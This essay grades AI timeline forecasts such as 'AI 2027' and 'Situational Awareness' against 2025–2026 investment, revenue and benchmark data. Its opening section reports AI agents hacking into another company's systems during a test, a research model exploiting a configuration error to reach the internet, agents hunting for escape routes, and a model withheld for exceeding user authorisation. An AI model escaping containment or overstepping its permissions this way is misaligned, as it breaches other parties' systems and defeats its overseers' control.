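A developer can also choose to slow down even when it has the chips, money and data to continue. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. In August, OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which included pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run. Some research continued, but improving the security of OpenAI's research systems caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

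In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents searched for ways to escape and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found.

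OpenAI also abandoned the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months after dropping the earlier model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress at OpenAI, they would have set it back by only about a fifth of a doubling, assuming a doubling time of four months. A permanent safety measure can also cause only a small delay. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. If that applied to all of a company's compute, and its compute grew fourfold a year, the company would fall about seven weeks behind and then progress at the same rate as before.

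A delay of years would require much longer pauses, and probably an agreement among competitors or a law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone. A company that pauses by itself loses customers to its rivals, and so has less revenue to help fund its next model.

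Deliberate restraint differs from the other limits because better AI makes it more likely. OpenAI paused because its agents had become good enough at hacking to escape their test environments. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, and that OpenAI tightened its monitoring further as a result. If capabilities keep growing at the recent rate, the reasons to stop will get stronger too. A forecaster who extends the trend through 2028 is therefore also predicting that companies and governments will see those dangers increase and mostly continue development anyway.

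## How forecasts on both sides have turned out

Most published dates for AGI are still in the future, but Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of AGI in 2010 was wrong. More recent forecasters on both sides also predicted investment, test scores and revenue for 2025 and 2026, and we can already check many of those predictions.

### The inputs in *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave both growth rates for AI's inputs and a date for AI that could do a researcher's work. The table compares what his trends implied for 2025 with public data from mid-2025.

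| Quantity | His trend | Public data and estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 3.2 times more each year | A third to a half of the trend at OpenAI and Anthropic, about twice the trend at xAI |
| Gain from better algorithms | 3.2-fold a year | Between 1.6-fold and 6.3-fold a year |
| Largest training cluster | About 300,000 advanced chips | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| World investment in AI | About $300 billion | $320 billion planned by the four largest spenders, some of it for other purposes |
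| AI chips shipped | 15–20 million | 12–16 million |
| Share of US electricity | About 3% | 2.3–2.9%, including contracts for future supply |

Investment and chip production were close to his trend, but the largest single clusters were only a third to a half of the size it implied. Companies were buying the chips but had trouble connecting, powering and cooling so many of them in one place.

The evidence on effective compute is weaker because companies rarely publish their training compute and estimates of algorithmic progress span a very wide range. If training compute grew 3.2-fold a year, effective compute could have grown anywhere from fivefold to 20-fold a year, or from about 125-fold to 8,000-fold over three years. Aschenbrenner's figure of 1,000 lies within that range, so the data are consistent with it, but also with much slower progress.

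He was less accurate about revenue. He expected a leading company's AI revenue to reach $10 billion a year by early 2025, and Microsoft reported $13 billion that January. But he expected $100 billion by the middle of 2026, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged revenue to be well behind that pace. The scorecard also marks as wrong his prediction that openly released models would fade, because two Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the best proprietary models. It leaves open his main prediction, an automated AI researcher by 2027. With 18 months to go, no AI had shown it could do research from start to finish on its own.

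### *AI 2027* and its percentage of pace

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its own writers to grade it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

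The percentage compares how long the scenario took to reach a given level with how long the world took. In the scenario, which began in April 2025, AI companies were worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value by October. The scenario therefore took nearly three months (to the end of June) and OpenAI took six (to the start of October), so valuations moved at a little under half the predicted pace, which the forecasters themselves put at 44%.

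Dividing the scenario's timeline by this percentage gives a new forecast. In the scenario, getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after the start. At 65% of the pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or roughly December 2027 to June 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

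An average pace conceals large differences between the measures:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Value of a leading AI company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
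| AI's speed-up of software research | A rising path from April 2025 | 17% of the predicted pace |

The time-horizon score depends on which prediction is graded. Horizons grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph that accompanied the scenario, but that graph contained an error. The score of 1.04 is a fairer measure of the model's accuracy, though 0.66 reflects the forecast that readers saw.

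The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts and chose an averaging method that gave a lower score. It reported that the mean over 15 individual predictions was 75% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario, and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 were about compute, so the group averaged by category instead and got 58–66%. In August it dropped the old benchmark predictions, which included a clear miss, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly been right. It isn't obvious which way this moved the result. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from about October 2025, put progress about one month behind the scenario over six months, a pace of about 83%.

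The blog Second Thoughts argued that the headline figure gave too little weight to the 17%, because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the low score came mostly from a revised starting point. They now think AI was helping less in April 2025 than they had believed, so by the end of that year it had only reached the level at which the scenario began. This is a good defence of their predicted growth rate, but the lower level also matters because AI that helps less today speeds up the next model's development less.

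The scenario did worst on politics and public opinion. It predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and given them priority for computing power, but there was no sign of this. The group erred most in predicting how much the public would care about AI, at least on the survey it had chosen to track. It had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and concedes that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't secure even against their own agents. However, the scenario was nearly right about the gap between Chinese and American models, predicting that Chinese models would be about six months behind when the measured gap was about seven.

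A central version of the April 2025 model predicts an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. That already looks difficult to meet. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes in February, and it would have to double every seven weeks to reach 120 hours by December. At the fastest growth rate METR has published, it would reach only about 15 hours.

### The speed-up that the forecasters didn't expect

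In November, the measure with the worst score appeared to move ahead of schedule. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, a level they say was reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. At that point, 24 months of the scenario had passed in 19 months, a pace of about 126%.

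The two scores aren't strictly comparable. The 17% was for software research, whereas METR's estimate covers overall progress, including gains from more compute. If software supplied half of all progress, AI would have to make software research 2.4 times as fast to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 was 1.9.

If METR is right, even forecasters with very short timelines were too cautious. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the group's versions, had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. According to thezvi, the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

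A swing from 17% to 126% in nine months also shows how poorly anyone can measure this quantity. METR's own estimate had a wide range. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but Infobae reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also defended removing much of the evidence from METR's report, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

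### Why the biological anchors forecast was too slow

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, with a median date of 2050, also underestimated progress. The blogger Scott Alexander explains why in a retrospective, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient a year, but the true figure was about 200%. She was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power each dollar would buy, so in effect she predicted the boom in data centres.

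A thousandfold gain from algorithms takes 26 years at 30% a year and a little over six years at 200%. Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of how quickly the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, had fallen. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra had said she was least certain about this number and had rounded it down.

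Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, disagreed about what the mistake means. One suspected that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable. Alexander replied that she had used the only such study available at the time, so she had little choice. The reader pointed out that when Cotra later moved her dates earlier, she made about five changes to the model, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress. This suggests she had other numbers to adjust, but it isn't evidence that she adjusted them to please anyone.

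The anchors remain mostly untested. Erdil estimates that developers have already passed the lowest one without producing AGI, but reaching a much higher one might be enough.

### Erdil's revenue projections

In April 2025, Erdil drew three paths for Nvidia's revenue: linear growth of about $20 billion a quarter, exponential growth to $20 trillion in seven to eight years, and a preferred path whose growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Starting from about $156 billion a year in January 2025, and taking the first doubling on the preferred path to last as long as on the exponential one, the three paths give these values for October 2026:

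| Path | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| Linear | $296 billion |
| Preferred | $405–450 billion |
| Exponential | $450–525 billion |
| Actual (data-centre products only) | $430 billion |

The actual figure comes from Nvidia's reported data-centre sales of $107.6 billion for the quarter, and including its other products would raise the total somewhat. The linear path was much too low, as Erdil had expected. Revenue has grown by an average of almost $40 billion a quarter, about twice the linear rate.

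Erdil's preferred path and the exponential path have both held up well. They differ little over less than two years because revenue has doubled only once or twice, and the slowdown he expects builds up with each doubling. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter, or $520 billion a year, again falls between them. But if the first doubling takes a year, the preferred path reaches $1.4 trillion in January 2030 and the exponential path reaches $5 trillion. Erdil's case for a multi-decade timeline depends on the slowdown, which Nvidia's sales so far neither confirm nor rule out.

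He was too cautious about AI developers' revenue. In early 2025 he thought the leading companies might reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029. By 80,000 Hours' estimate, they were earning around $100 billion by October 2026. Professional analysts have also underestimated chipmakers' revenue. In 2023, they kept raising their estimates of Nvidia's future data-centre revenue (S&P Global, 2026). Between March and August 2026, estimates of the chipmaker Micron's 2027 revenue from its main type of memory rose 50%.

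Erdil's claim that revenue per chip was flat also looks out of date. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned about 50 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, and a year later it earned $1.82. A dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computing power by then, so revenue per unit of computing power rose less than revenue per dollar, by about 2.4-fold. Anthropic grew unusually fast, so the industry average probably rose less. The leading developers' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025. If the world's AI computing power tripled that year, revenue per unit rose by a little over half.

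Erdil saw no reason to expect a large increase before AI had automated much of the economy, and said a fall wouldn't surprise him. A 50% increase in one year is much smaller than a software-only explosion would produce, but he had thought an increase less likely than a fall.

### Surveys and shifting dates

At the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress for the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers. The AI Futures Project helped write the analysis, so forecasters with an interest in the predictions were again among those assessing them. The respondents expected the best model to score 88% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it scored 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. These errors are the reverse of what one would expect if forecasters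 simply mistook test scores for commercial value.

Longer-range forecasts, including Metaculus's median and the survey of AI researchers, have mostly moved earlier. A forecaster who has taken all the evidence into account should be as likely to move a date later as earlier. One big surprise could explain a large shift, but a long series of revisions toward earlier dates suggests that the first forecasts were too late.

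Not all forecasts have moved steadily earlier. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. These reversals give less reason to suspect a constant bias than a steady shift would, though they show how much a forecast can change within a year. None of these changes shows whether a forecast is correct. The forecasters in a survey read the same news and one another's forecasts, so they could all be moving toward the wrong answer.

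### Why the AGI dates remain untested

Forecasters have been most accurate about what companies buy. Cotra was right about spending and chip prices, and Aschenbrenner was roughly right about total investment. Companies announce these purchases in advance, and a spending trend can continue for a few years on existing contracts. Benchmark forecasts have been less reliable, even over a few months.

Forecasts of economic effects have erred in both directions. Aschenbrenner expected too much revenue, while Erdil and the AI Digest respondents expected too little. The blogger at Second Thoughts finds AI companies' revenue extraordinarily high for such a young technology but surprisingly low for systems with such high test scores.

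Forecasts of AI's effects on research are even harder to grade, because forecasters disagree about what happened. Sceptics have also been wrong about these effects. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, most collaborators had underestimated the agents' engineering ability, but the agents failed at research judgement, which no benchmark in these forecasts measures.

Even a perfect record on such predictions would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. A commenter at Second Thoughts describes *AI 2027* as two stories. In the first, AI improves steadily until early 2027, and in the second, it suddenly begins to take over most office work. All the grades so far cover the first story. The blog also argues that forecasters who expect explosive progress and those who expect a complicated, gradual process predict much the same events until strong AGI arrives. Lifland thinks this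 is overstated and that useful evidence will appear earlier if people run the experiments to find it.

Forecasts stated as probabilities also take a long time to test. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2026. If none appears, that will hardly count against him, since he gave that outcome a 91% chance. That result would favour a sceptic who gave 1% by a ratio of only 99 to 91.

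The end of 2027 will be more informative. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist by then. If we take the middle of that range, 50%, and a sceptic's estimate of 5%, the arrival of such AI would favour the short timeline by ten to one, while its absence would favour the sceptic by only 1.9 to one. A reasonable person could then still expect AGI in 2028 or 2029.

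A substantial deliberate slowdown, which the November forecast assumes won't happen, could also prevent that test. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or slow down and governments to then reach an international agreement. If companies and governments took that advice, 2027 could end without AGI, and it would still be unclear whether the forecast had been right.
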